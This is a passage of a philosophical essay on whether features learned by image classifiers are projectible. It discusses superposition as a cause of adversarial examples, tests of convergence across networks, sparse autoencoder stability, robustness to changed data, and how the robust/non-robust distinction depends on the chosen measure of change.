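This is an objection to *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified to the extent that the process behind it is reliable. Suppose an oncologist is right in 950 cases out of 1,000 and a medical AI in 990, and they disagree about whether a patient can have chemotherapy. A reliabilist would side with the AI. Rathkopf and Heinrichs answer that we also need to know what the AI's ten errors were like. We can usually judge a human expert without this information, because we make the same kinds of mistake ourselves and roughly know what to expect.

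The nature of the errors matters in deciding whether to use the AI. If each of its errors did ten times as much harm as one of the doctor's, its 10 errors would do twice as much harm as the doctor's 50. Strange errors are less clearly a reason to doubt a particular judgment. If new patients resemble the 1,000 on record, the AI still has a 99% chance of being right. The stronger worry is that we can't tell whether they do, because we don't know which differences between patients affect the AI. Like the gemmologist's notebook, its score is an accurate record that doesn't show which similarities matter.

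Humphreys suggested accepting only models whose answers never stray too far from the truth, with distance based on human judgments of similarity. Rathkopf and Heinrichs object that no amount of testing can prove that a model will never stray further than allowed, and that the rule might exclude accurate models in favour of less accurate ones whose mistakes seem more natural. The proposal would also make human salience the standard again. They conclude that without a theory of artefacts of the kind Buckner wants, people will have to live with strange errors.

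*The strangest error*, a philosophical reply from the Stuttgart supercomputing centre HLRS, argues that such a theory is impossible if Goodman's riddle has no solution. The theory would have to predict a network's artefacts without running the network, and the reply argues that this would amount to having a justified general principle of induction.

That reply sets too high a standard for the theory. Mathematicians can predict exactly where the Gibbs overshoot will appear, and engineers can predict which networks will produce checkerboards, without having solved the riddle. They rely on mathematics and on ordinary knowledge of how their instruments work, just as people rely on ordinary knowledge when they expect emeralds to stay green. A sceptic could question that knowledge too, but then lens flares would be as mysterious as adversarial examples. The reply is more convincing against a complete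 theory that would list every artefact of every network in advance.

### Too many features in too little space

Since 2022, researchers have had a candidate for a specific cause: *superposition*, in which a network stores more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions (separate values). A layer with 20 values has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another, so if it stores 100 features, some of their directions must overlap. The overlap causes little trouble as long as most features are absent from most inputs.

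The cost is *interference*, which a short formula makes clear. Suppose feature i is present with strength aᵢ and has direction vᵢ, a list of numbers of length 1. The network's reading of feature j is then

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ × (vᵢ · vⱼ), with the sum taken over all the other features

The dot product vᵢ · vⱼ is 0 if the two directions are at right angles, so each term in the sum measures how much another feature changes the reading of feature j.

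An invented example shows how small amounts add up. Suppose the direction for "gibbon" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 other features, and the network ignores any reading below 0.25. An ordinary picture of a panda might contain two of those features at full strength, which add 0.2 to the gibbon reading, so the network ignores it. Now suppose an adversary starts with a picture that contains none of the features and changes each one by at most 0.05. Changing "gibbon" directly adds 0.05 to its reading, and changing the 50 others adds 50 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.25. The total is 0.30, so the network classifies the picture as a gibbon, although most of the reading comes from features unrelated to gibbons.

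Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. It would explain why the alterations look like noise, since they consist of many unrelated features. An adversary can also cause false readings at every layer, because those in one layer become inputs to the next.

### Changing one thing and watching the other

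Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on toy models that represent 100 features with only 20 units and then try to reconstruct all 100. In such a model, researchers know what the features are and can measure the superposition. They can also control it, because a model represents more features when each one is present less often. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 models, with features that were present between 10% and 100% of the time. They then looked for small changes to the inputs, a tenth of the average input's length, that would spoil the reconstruction.

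The models with more superposition were more vulnerable. The main exception was when features paired up in opposite directions, which temporarily made the models more robust. Changing how often features occur also changes the data, so this comparison alone couldn't show that superposition caused the vulnerability.

The researchers therefore tried the reverse, leaving the data alone and training new models partly on adversarial inputs. These models became more robust and stored fewer features per unit. Gorton and Lewis found that the average interference between features was about twice as high in a standard model as in a robust one. Some robust models resisted attacks better than their level of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

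The evidence from real networks is less direct, because nobody can yet adjust superposition in them or list their true features. Gorton and Lewis applied *sparse autoencoders* to versions of the image classifier ResNet18 that had been trained to resist attacks of different sizes. These autoencoders are auxiliary networks that describe the activity in a layer as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. For a given number of entries, they described activity in the more robust versions more accurately. Less superposition in those versions would explain this. Another possible explanation is that the activity in a robust network varies in fewer ways, which would make it easier to describe however much the features overlapped.

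They also counted how many dictionary entries were active for ordinary pictures and for pictures altered by two attacks, one working in a single step and the other in many small steps.

| Part of ResNet18 | Ordinary pictures | Single-step attack | Many-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Stage 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

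The last figure is consistent with an adversary who activates many features at once and exploits the errors layer by layer. But an autoencoder might also need more entries to describe unusual activity, whatever caused it.

### Which features does robust training drop?

Gorton and Lewis didn't establish why training against attacks should reduce superposition. In August 2026, Elimadi proposed in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that this training makes a network discard its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store.

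Elimadi used the same kind of toy model, with 100 features and 20 units, and decided beforehand which features would be non-robust. He multiplied 30 features by 6.0 to make them strong and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them faint. At all four settings tested, the models trained against attacks kept the 30 strong features and dropped the 70 faint ones. At two of those settings, the models with standard training dropped no features.

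The result is clean, but the set-up makes it less surprising. The model has to reproduce its inputs, and its loss depends on squared errors, so a strong feature counts for 900 times as much as a faint one. All 70 faint features together make up about a quarter of one per cent of the total squared signal. The adversary could make changes of length about 1, while no faint feature ever exceeded 0.2. A model that has to withstand such changes loses almost nothing by ignoring the faint features.

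"Non-robust" also means something different here, because Ilyas and colleagues require a non-robust feature to predict a label, and Elimadi's models have no labels. The experiment shows that robust training can reduce superposition by removing weak signals, but it can't show whether the signals a real classifier removes were good evidence about the animals in its pictures.

### More features can go with more robustness

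Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that robust training doesn't always reduce overlap between features, though it should if overlap were the main cause of vulnerability. They used an autoencoder to estimate a network's number of "effective" features, which depends on how evenly activity is spread among the features. Four features with equal shares count as 4, but if one has 97% of the activity and the other three have 1% each, they count as about 1.2.

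On simple tasks with plenty of capacity, adversarial training could make networks more robust and raise this number. On harder tasks, or in smaller networks, the number fell. So the toy models may show what happens when capacity is limited, rather than a general law. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that Gorton and Lewis used one proxy for superposition in their toy models and a different one in ResNet18, so the two sets of results are hard to compare directly.

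The arrangement of the features may matter more than their number. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built small networks in which they could calculate the most damaging change from the features' overlaps alone. A standard attack found changes that matched these predictions with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When the network had one dimension for every class, it learned directions at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

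They then tested *vision transformers*, a common type of image classifier, and limited how many dimensions the network had for telling the ten CIFAR-10 classes apart. With only two dimensions, the overlaps between classes predicted the side effects of an attack. For example, an alteration that made the network classify a truck as a car might also raise its score for ship and lower its score for horse. The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89. With ten dimensions it fell to 0.16, so these overlaps explain little about how attacks work when the network has more dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not necessary.

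### A fault in the storage or in the feature?

Suppose that an adversary gets a network to classify a picture of a panda as a gibbon entirely through interference between features. The network may have learned good signs of a gibbon, but the altered picture need not contain any of them. The error comes from the way the network stores those signs, so it gives us no reason to think that the signs themselves are like grue. Stevinson and colleagues similarly say that the same feature can be robust or brittle, depending on whether its direction overlaps with others that affect the decision.

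This requires distinguishing a property of the picture from the network's reading of it. Under Ilyas and colleagues' definition, the feature is the reading, including anything unrelated that affects it. The reading may therefore be non-robust even when the property, such as a gibbon's long arms, is robust. Such a reading resembles a containment, in which a useful feature is mixed with unrelated ones.

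However, overlaps between features can't explain the relabelling experiment on their own. The new network, trained on the alterations, classified ordinary pictures much better than chance. It could hardly have done so if the overlaps were arbitrary, because it would have learned combinations of features that mean nothing in those pictures. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the alterations contain interfering combinations of "genuinely useful circuits". This would explain the result only if the features that overlap with "gibbon" are also at least slightly correlated with gibbons in ordinary pictures.

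The experiments by Stevinson and colleagues show how that could happen. When the inputs to their small networks were unrelated, each network arranged its features differently, and only 5% of attacks on one also worked on another. When the inputs were strongly correlated, the networks arranged their features in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred. The data had determined which features overlapped, so networks trained on the same data can share an artefact. Interference might therefore produce both kinds of adversarial example, those like Nakkiran's that exploit a quirk of one network and those that carry information about the data. Training a new network on the altered inputs from these small models would test this directly.

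In the 2019 experiments, robust training made the network slightly less accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, which is another reason to think that some non-robust features are predictive. If the network dropped non-robust features, as Elimadi's toy models did, some of them were probably helping it to recognise ordinary pictures. Accuracy might also have fallen because the network had less room for features of every kind, in which case some of the features it lost could have been robust.

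If interference is the cause, it also indicates how far one may project the network's readings. The readings are reliable on pictures that activate few features at a time, in combinations typical of the training data. They become unreliable when many weak features activate together in an unfamiliar combination, whether an adversary or a new camera produced it.

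## Tests that leave human judgement out

Goodman and Quine both explained projectibility partly by facts about people. Boyd's account avoids this, but applying it requires finding out what causes a pattern, which nobody has done for most learned features. Researchers could instead check whether independent learners find the same feature, or whether it still predicts the label when the data change. Neither test seems to require asking a person or knowing the cause.

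### What agreement could show

If networks with different designs and training methods all learn the same feature, the reason might be that the feature belongs to the things in the pictures. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, connects this idea to a dispute about science. Structural realists think scientists discover structures that exist in nature, while structural idealists think people construct them to organise experience and make predictions. Culcu argues that if networks discover real patterns, those with different designs should converge, but if they construct their features, we need to know which biases shaped them.

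Culcu also used these distinctions to classify five machine learning papers. Three treated the structure in networks as constructed, and none took the realist view. One person classified all five, so the result is weak evidence about the field. It also concerns what researchers assume rather than what networks do. But experiments can test the prediction about convergence.

Convergence wouldn't prove discovery, though. Surveyors will also agree if they copied the same faulty map or their compasses have the same defect. Networks can share training pictures, a design or an *objective* (the quantity that training is meant to raise or lower), and any of these could lead them to the same feature. In our earlier example, all networks trained on pictures from the two websites could learn to use the compression grid. Their agreement would show that the grid is in those pictures, but not that it indicates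 a dog anywhere else. Networks that give the same answer for every red-cornered picture could also all be wrong about the yellow-cornered ones.

### Four ways to learn from the same pictures

Buckner suggested comparing networks of many designs. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, varied the training method instead. They point out that if someone stamps a meaningless mark on training pictures, a network can learn to link the mark with a label. So they thought that being useful for classification was too weak a test, and proposed that a truly useful feature should help under several training methods. They used four:

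- *Supervised learning* is the ordinary method, which trains a network on labelled pictures.
- *Contrastive learning* trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture and different outputs for different pictures.
- *Masked image modelling* hides parts of a picture and trains a network to fill them in.
- *Diffusion* adds random noise to a picture and trains a network to remove it.

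Only supervised learning uses labels. To see what the other networks had learned, Li and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on their outputs, using labelled pictures.

In their definition, a feature g is a filter that turns each picture into one containing only that feature. Its relative usefulness under a training method T is

RU(g, T) = accuracy after training on the filtered pictures / accuracy after training on the original pictures

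For example, if a method reaches 80% accuracy with the original pictures and 60% with the filtered ones, the score is 0.75. Dividing by the accuracy with the original pictures keeps a method that does badly on all pictures from lowering every feature's score. The feature's *cross-paradigm* relative usefulness is its lowest score across the methods.

Li and colleagues used supervised networks to make filtered pictures, in much the same way as Ilyas and colleagues. They ran their tests on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has small pictures in 200 classes.

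| Lowest relative usefulness | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Robust features | 0.791 | 0.672 |
| Non-robust features | 0.307 | 0.134 |

The paper gives 0.134 as the minimum, but its detailed results include a lower score of 0.074 for contrastive learning. With supervised learning alone, the Tiny-ImageNet scores were 0.880 and 0.645, so the non-robust features did much worse when the method changed. Li and colleagues conclude that the non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning, not real features.

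The way the pictures were made suggests another explanation for the low scores. In the non-robust pictures, as in the relabelling experiment, the label matched a faint alteration, not the visible contents. Supervised training uses the label, so it rewards a network for finding the alteration. A network trained to fill in hidden patches can do well by learning about the visible contents, and it may never record the alteration. The linear classifier would then have little information for predicting the label. The robust pictures could be changed by any amount, so their visible contents could match the label. The low scores may therefore show that some methods miss faint patterns, rather than that the patterns don't predict the label.

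Contrastive learning also depends partly on human judgement. Engineers alter the two copies of each picture by choosing changes that they think leave the object the same, such as cropping and recolouring. This trains the network to ignore differences that people consider irrelevant.

### Each method has its own fragile features

Another objection is that the non-robust features in the main experiment suited supervised learning best because they all came from supervised networks. Other methods may have non-robust features of their own. To test this, Li and colleagues started from random noise and extracted patterns from networks trained without labels. They then trained new networks on each set of patterns with all four methods, and measured accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, where chance is 10%.

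| Source of the patterns | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive network | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked-modelling network | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion network | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

The patterns from the contrastive and diffusion networks transferred poorly. Those from the masked-modelling network did barely better with masked modelling than with contrastive learning. This partly answers the objection, because the lack of transfer isn't limited to supervised networks.

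A contrastive network trained on pictures that look like noise classified 60% of ordinary pictures correctly, so the patterns it learned must carry information about the classes. This makes it harder to call these features unreal. Other methods fail to use that information, perhaps in the way that people fail to see ultraviolet markings on flowers. Agreement between methods is evidence that a feature is real, but a lack of agreement is much weaker evidence that it isn't.

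Adversarial examples showed a similar division. Those made for one supervised network often fooled supervised networks of other designs but rarely fooled networks trained by other methods, even those of the same design. The division isn't absolute. An attack on the contrastive objective lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, but a simplified attack, which just pushed the network's output for the altered picture away from its output for the original, lowered it to 33.2%.

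Li and colleagues also found that the "robust" features were not very robust. They used AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks than in the 2019 experiments. A supervised network trained on robust pictures kept an accuracy of 18.9% against changes of Euclidean length 0.5, close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues had reported. But when they instead limited the change to each value to 4/255, and used a source network trained to resist such changes, accuracy was 3.5% with supervised learning, 2.7% with masked modelling and 0.2% with contrastive learning. Crawford and colleagues later found that the filtered pictures still contain non-robust features, which fits these results. So resistance to small changes may not be why the pictures called robust did better across methods in the main comparison.

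### Do large networks converge?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the much broader claim that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow and learn more tasks, whatever their design, objective or type of data. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

Huh and colleagues compare two networks by finding the ten pictures that each treats as most similar to a given picture. If the two lists share three pictures, the score is 0.3, and they average this score over many pictures. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on more tasks were more alike. They also compared vision networks with language models on 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions, giving the vision networks only the pictures and the language models only the captions. Better language models agreed more with the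 vision networks, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement.

They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to tell whether two observations, a and b, came from nearby moments. With enough data and a good enough network, the similarity it assigns to them will be, up to a constant,

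log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. If cows appear in 2% of scenes, grass in 10% and both in 1%, the ratio is 0.01 / (0.02 × 0.1) = 5, so cows and grass occur together five times as often as by chance. In the idealised world, each event corresponds to exactly one picture and one description, so this ratio is the same for pictures and for words. A network that learns from pictures and one that learns from text should therefore learn the same similarities.

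Huh and colleagues calculated how similar colours are from how often they occur together in CIFAR-10 pictures, and separately from language models trained on text. Both results roughly matched how similar the colours look to people. This is some evidence that a learner without human eyes can recover something like the "spacing of qualities" that Quine thought people inherit. However, human perception had already influenced the data, because people wrote the text and engineers design colour cameras to suit human eyes.

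The argument also shows why convergence may not be enough for projectibility. Networks that converge on these probabilities will all associate cows with grass, so a cow on a beach may mislead them all. The probabilities also don't distinguish green from grue, since all the data come from before 2030.

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks favour simple functions. Only the first cause clearly comes from the world. The preference for simple functions is an inductive bias that the networks share, so it could produce agreement that does not come from the world. Huh and colleagues add that researchers may prefer systems that resemble people, and that a network built for one special purpose may do well with shortcuts that have little to do with reality.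 Many image classifiers are built for one such purpose.

### Later tests of convergence

Researchers have since found that how much networks appear to agree depends heavily on how agreement is measured. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can look more alike by chance. Some common scores rise when a network's outputs contain more numbers, even if the networks have nothing in common. Deeper networks also have more layers to compare, and researchers often report only the best match, which tends to rise with the number of comparisons.

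To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer described the pictures, recalculated the best match many times, and counted only agreement above what shuffling produced. The correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision networks then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. They conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which things they place close together, but not in the distances between them.

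In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. When they enlarged the collection from 1,024 captioned pictures to 15 million, every picture had much closer neighbours, and the overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in a vision network and in a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For a photograph of a car, the nearest neighbour in the vision network might be another car in the same pose, while in the language model it might be a caption about the same model of car. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, the agreement between vision and language stayed stable as the collection grew.

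*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the fall is at least partly an effect of scale, because ten neighbours cover a much smaller region in a larger collection. Koepke and colleagues would accept this, since they enlarged the collection to test finer distinctions. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) found a different pattern among language models, which agreed strongly overall but less about close neighbours. That comparison didn't involve vision networks, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with the other results.

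The agreement between vision and language supports broad categories such as "dog" and "car", but it gives almost no support to a faint texture, because a caption wouldn't mention one.

Networks can also score as similar without having learned anything. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems. On a scale from 0 to 1, average similarity was 0.864 for models with random weights and 0.612 for trained models. The trained models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), although the reverse was true in mathematics. Gröger and colleagues found that this measure, among others, is inflated in wide networks, so the figures may be too high. They still show that a high score can come from something other than success in representing the world.

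A shared design or training objective could explain some of the agreement. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared three language models with the same general design and a fourth with a different one. By one measure, the three were more alike than any of them was to the fourth, but a second measure didn't show this difference. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that the training objective is crucial to whether similarities between vision networks carry over from one set of images to another.

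### Shared features tend to be recognisable

The best evidence that agreement between networks reflects more than their design comes from Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They gave 162 vision networks 22,248 pictures of objects and summarised each network's grouping of the pictures in 50 dimensions, such as one that is high for animals. They measured how consistently each dimension recurred in the other networks. Differences in design, objective, training data and size didn't explain which dimensions recurred, and untrained networks scored close to the minimum.

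The researchers also asked people to look at the pictures that scored highest on each of 1,059 dimensions. People found no recognisable pattern in 78% of the least shared dimensions, but in only 4% of the most shared ones. So a test that uses no human judgement still tends to select features that people recognise.

This could be because people and networks respond to the same structure in the world, but it could also be because of how people chose the images. The pictures show objects from 1,854 everyday categories, and people took and collected the photographs that most of these networks learned from. When people choose pictures because they can name what is in them, the collection will contain many regularities that match those names.

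We also can't learn much about faint textures from this method. It starts from the overall similarity between pictures, so a pattern that barely affects this similarity will hardly appear among the 50 dimensions, even if it predicts the label well. The unrecognisable dimensions mattered about as much as the shared ones within each network's own grouping of the pictures.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a more basic objection, which applies even to perfect agreement. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, dogs cause a certain state in a brain or network, and a horse in poor light sometimes causes it too. The state might represent dogs and sometimes be mistaken, or it might correctly represent "dog, or horse in poor light". The correlations are the same either way, so finding the same state in a second network doesn't settle which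 it represents. Landau and Keren suggest studying what the rest of the network does with the state, and what counts as success or failure for the system. This could settle what a feature represents, but it would leave open whether we may project it.

### Finding the same features twice

Disagreement is also hard to interpret, as research on sparse autoencoders shows. Many researchers hoped that an autoencoder's dictionary would list the features a network really uses. If it did, two autoencoders trained on the same network should find mostly the same features.

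Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the entries in each pair's two dictionaries one to one, choosing the matches that made the dictionaries as similar as possible. They counted an entry as shared if it and its match had a similarity of at least 0.7, both in what activated them and in what they contributed to the reconstruction.

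The two autoencoders shared 42% of their entries when trained on Pythia 160M, a small language model, with dictionaries of about 32,000 entries. They shared 30% on the larger Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 entries. Training more autoencoders increased the number of matched entries only slowly, and about 35% of the entries in one Pythia dictionary appeared in none of eight others.

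On average, shared entries were easier to explain than unshared ones, but some unshared entries were also easy to understand. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, which is a real pattern in legal writing.

Agreement also depended on the type of autoencoder. An older type was more stable, and earlier studies had found that its dictionaries for GPT-2 shared more than 90% of their entries, though those dictionaries were smaller. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a network's activity rather than a complete list of its true features. In Culcu's terms, the boundaries between entries are at least partly constructed. This doesn't make the underlying activity unreal, since all the autoencoders for a given layer were dividing up the same activity.

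### How far a feature reaches

Testing a feature on changed data is a more direct way to find out whether it is projectible. The result is a matter of degree, because a feature can keep predicting after some changes and fail after others. We can define a feature's *reach* as the range of conditions in which it still predicts.

A researcher could measure a feature's reach by calculating its usefulness, E[y · f(x)], separately for each of several data sources and taking the lowest value. The numbers below are invented.

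| Feature | Original pictures | Pictures from a new website | Blurred pictures | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression grid | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fur texture | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Overall shape | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The grid is the best predictor in the original collection and the worst elsewhere. The fur texture still works on pictures from the new website but not on the blurred ones. Overall shape is never the best predictor on sharp pictures, but it works across the widest range of pictures.

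Before 2019, researchers who study changes in data had already attributed such failures to networks' reliance on superficial correlations, which predict the label in one collection but may not hold in another. On this view, non-robust features are a special case, and an adversary looks for the worst change in the data. Experiments can reveal this reliance without small adversarial changes. In 2019 Dong Yin and colleagues filtered ImageNet pictures so heavily that only the finest detail remained and people saw plain grey. Networks trained and tested on these pictures still got about half of them right.

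Engstrom and colleagues agreed that small changes are only a tiny part of what a network should withstand. They expected a wider range of changes to reveal even more non-robust features.

The evidence is mixed on whether adversarial training helps with changes other than the small ones it targets, as it should if resistance to small changes were a good sign of reach. It helps against changes to fine and medium detail, but in one test it cut accuracy on foggy pictures from 85.7% to 55.3%. Fog mostly alters the broad pattern of light and dark, which adversarially trained networks depend on more than standard ones do. In the medical images that Mouton and colleagues studied, however, the robust network lost much less accuracy than the standard one after changes such as blurring and compression. Fine patterns can survive fog and coarse ones can survive blurring, so neither kind of feature reaches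 further in general.

### People's similarities on new data

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks do better on changed data if they group pictures more as people do. They adjusted one network to match people's judgements about which of three pictures is the odd one out. They then used that network to produce many similar judgements, and trained other vision networks on these.

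The adjusted networks often did better on new tasks. When they had only one labelled example of each class, their accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons across ten collections. It also rose on four tests in which the training and test pictures showed different subgroups of the same classes. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that networks tend to misclassify, it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

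These results suggest that the similarities people notice apply broadly. They don't show that faint patterns apply less broadly, because the study compared adjusted networks with ordinary ones, not robust features with non-robust ones. The adjusted networks may have kept their faint patterns and used them alongside the new groupings.

The adjustment also made the networks more like one another, in this case because Muttenthaler and colleagues had trained them on the same simulated human judgements.

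### Who chooses the changes?

A test on changed data can still depend on human judgement through the choice of data. ImageNet-A contains photographs that people classify better than networks do, so it favours networks that become more like people. A collection of photographs that people misclassify and networks get right would instead favour features that people miss.

Testing a feature on every possible change wouldn't help, because the no-free-lunch theorems imply that every feature fails somewhere. For any finite list of changes, a feature has a twin that matches it on the whole list and reverses elsewhere. Researchers can rule out the twin that reverses on yellow corners by adding yellow-cornered pictures, but those pictures don't rule out one that reverses on violet.

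The same limitation applies to the definition of a robust feature, which depends on a chosen set of perturbations, and to Li and colleagues' test, which depends on a chosen set of training methods. In each case the calculation needs no human judgement once the set is fixed, but it can't be used to decide what belongs in the set.

People can, however, choose the set without relying on what they notice. A hospital that wants to predict illness from scans, as in the earlier example, can list the scanners it uses and the groups of patients it treats, and check whether a feature predicts illness in all of them, without anyone needing to see the pattern in the scans. The hospital's purposes determine which conditions matter, but not whether the feature passes. Proposals based on causal invariance set a stricter test, which also requires the relation between the feature and the illness to have the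 same cause everywhere, but researchers would then need to know something about the causes.

If the hospital buys a new scanner, results from the old one support using the feature only if the two machines are similar in the relevant respects. An engineer who knows how both scanners form an image can often judge this without seeing the pattern. Someone who has only the accuracy scores has to collect new scans and wait to see which patients fall ill.

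## Does human perception draw the line between robust and non-robust?

Whether a feature counts as robust depends on which changes to a picture count as small, and researchers usually pick changes that they expect people to overlook. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a "fundamentally human phenomenon", because there is no reason to expect a network to avoid a predictive feature just because it is fragile under changes that people chose to count as small.

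Buckner takes "non-robust" to mean "incomprehensible to humans", and infers that non-robust features are not natural in Quine's sense, so they lie outside the sense of similarity that evolution gave us. But the formal definition depends only on a feature, a distribution and a set of changes, not on whether people can comprehend the feature. His inference therefore holds only if people don't respond to features that small changes can reverse. For the distinction to match human perception completely, people would also have to rely on the features that small changes can't reverse. Researchers have tested both claims on people, but an example that doesn't involve people shows how much the distinction depends on the choice of changes.

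### Two ways to measure a change

Ilyas and colleagues analyse a simple case in which the inputs of each class form a bell-shaped cloud. The clouds have the same shape, with their centres at μ for one class and −μ for the other:

x ~ N(y·μ, Σ)

Here y is the label, +1 or −1, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which measures how widely the inputs spread in each direction. If the coordinates vary independently within each class, the most accurate classifier multiplies each coordinate by its class mean divided by its variance, adds the results and outputs the sign of the total.

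In an invented example, each input has two coordinates. Coordinate 1 averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Coordinate 2 averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Coordinate 2 predicts the class better, because its class means are two standard deviations from zero, while those of coordinate 1 are only one. The best classifier gives coordinate 1 a weight of 1 and coordinate 2 a weight of 0.1 / 0.05² = 40.

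Now suppose an adversary can move every input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.2. The bottom row of the table describes a classifier trained to resist such changes.

| Classifier | Accuracy with no attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate 1 alone | 84.1% | 78.8% |
| Coordinate 2 alone | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Best combination | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| Combination after robust training | 85.4% | 79.6% |

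On coordinate 2, a change of 0.2 covers the whole distance between the class means, so the adversary can make a typical member of one class look like a typical member of the other. On coordinate 1, the same change covers only a tenth of the distance between the means.

The adversary measures changes by ordinary length. The data suggest a different measure, which divides each change by the standard deviation of its coordinate. By that measure (the *Mahalanobis distance*), a change of 0.2 has a size of 0.2 along coordinate 1 and 4 along coordinate 2. Ilyas and colleagues prove that the classifier's vulnerability comes from the mismatch between the two measures. They consider an adversary who can make any change but pays a penalty for its size, at a rate C. The attack then raises the loss by

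tr[(I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)²] − d

where d is the number of coordinates, I is the identity matrix and tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. (The loss here measures how improbable an input is for its class, so it isn't an error rate.) With independent coordinates, each one contributes

(Cσ² / (Cσ² − 1))² − 1

where σ² is its variance. If C is 500, coordinate 1 contributes 0.004 and coordinate 2 contributes 24. If we keep the total variance the same but divide it equally between the coordinates, they contribute only 0.016 together. The theorem states that an equal division always gives the lowest figure for a given total. The two measures then agree, apart from an overall change of scale.

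A second theorem describes what robust training does about the mismatch. The classifier still learns the true class means, but it replaces Σ with a blend of Σ and the identity matrix:

Σ_r = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²)

The number λ gets smaller as the adversary gets stronger. If λ is 4, the classifier treats coordinate 2 as if its standard deviation were 0.53, about ten times the true figure. The weight on coordinate 2 therefore drops from 40 times that of coordinate 1 to about half, which produces the bottom row of the table. The classifier now relies far less on coordinate 2, its better source of evidence, because an adversary could tamper with it. Ilyas and colleagues describe robust training as imposing a prior on the features a classifier learns. This prior is an inductive bias that depends on which adversary is chosen.

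### The same feature in different units

Suppose we record coordinate 2 in units one-twentieth as large. Its class means are now +2 and −2, and its standard deviation is 1. It carries the same information and still classifies 97.7% of the inputs correctly. But a change of 0.2 in the new units lowers its accuracy only to 96.4%, so it is now robust to a change of that numerical size and loses less accuracy than coordinate 1 does.

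Ilyas and colleagues rescale the output of every feature but not the inputs, and the limit on the adversary applies to the inputs. Whether a feature is non-robust therefore depends on how changes to the input are measured, as well as on the feature itself.

For features that are weighted sums, robustness is a separate test from usefulness only if someone chooses a measure from outside the data. Under the data's own measure, Goh's formula subtracts the same amount from every feature's usefulness, so the most useful feature is always the most robust.

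### Measures that don't come from people

That measure can come from an instrument instead of human eyesight. A camera's sensor makes random errors of a known size, and an engineer can measure how much dust on the lens or vibration in the mount changes a picture. If the instrument that records coordinate 2 makes errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 in the original units, the coordinate's accuracy falls only from 97.7% to 97.5%. If the standard deviation is 0.2, accuracy falls to 68.6%. Changing the units doesn't alter these results, because it rescales the errors too. How well the feature works with a given instrument is therefore a fact that doesn't depend on what people can see.

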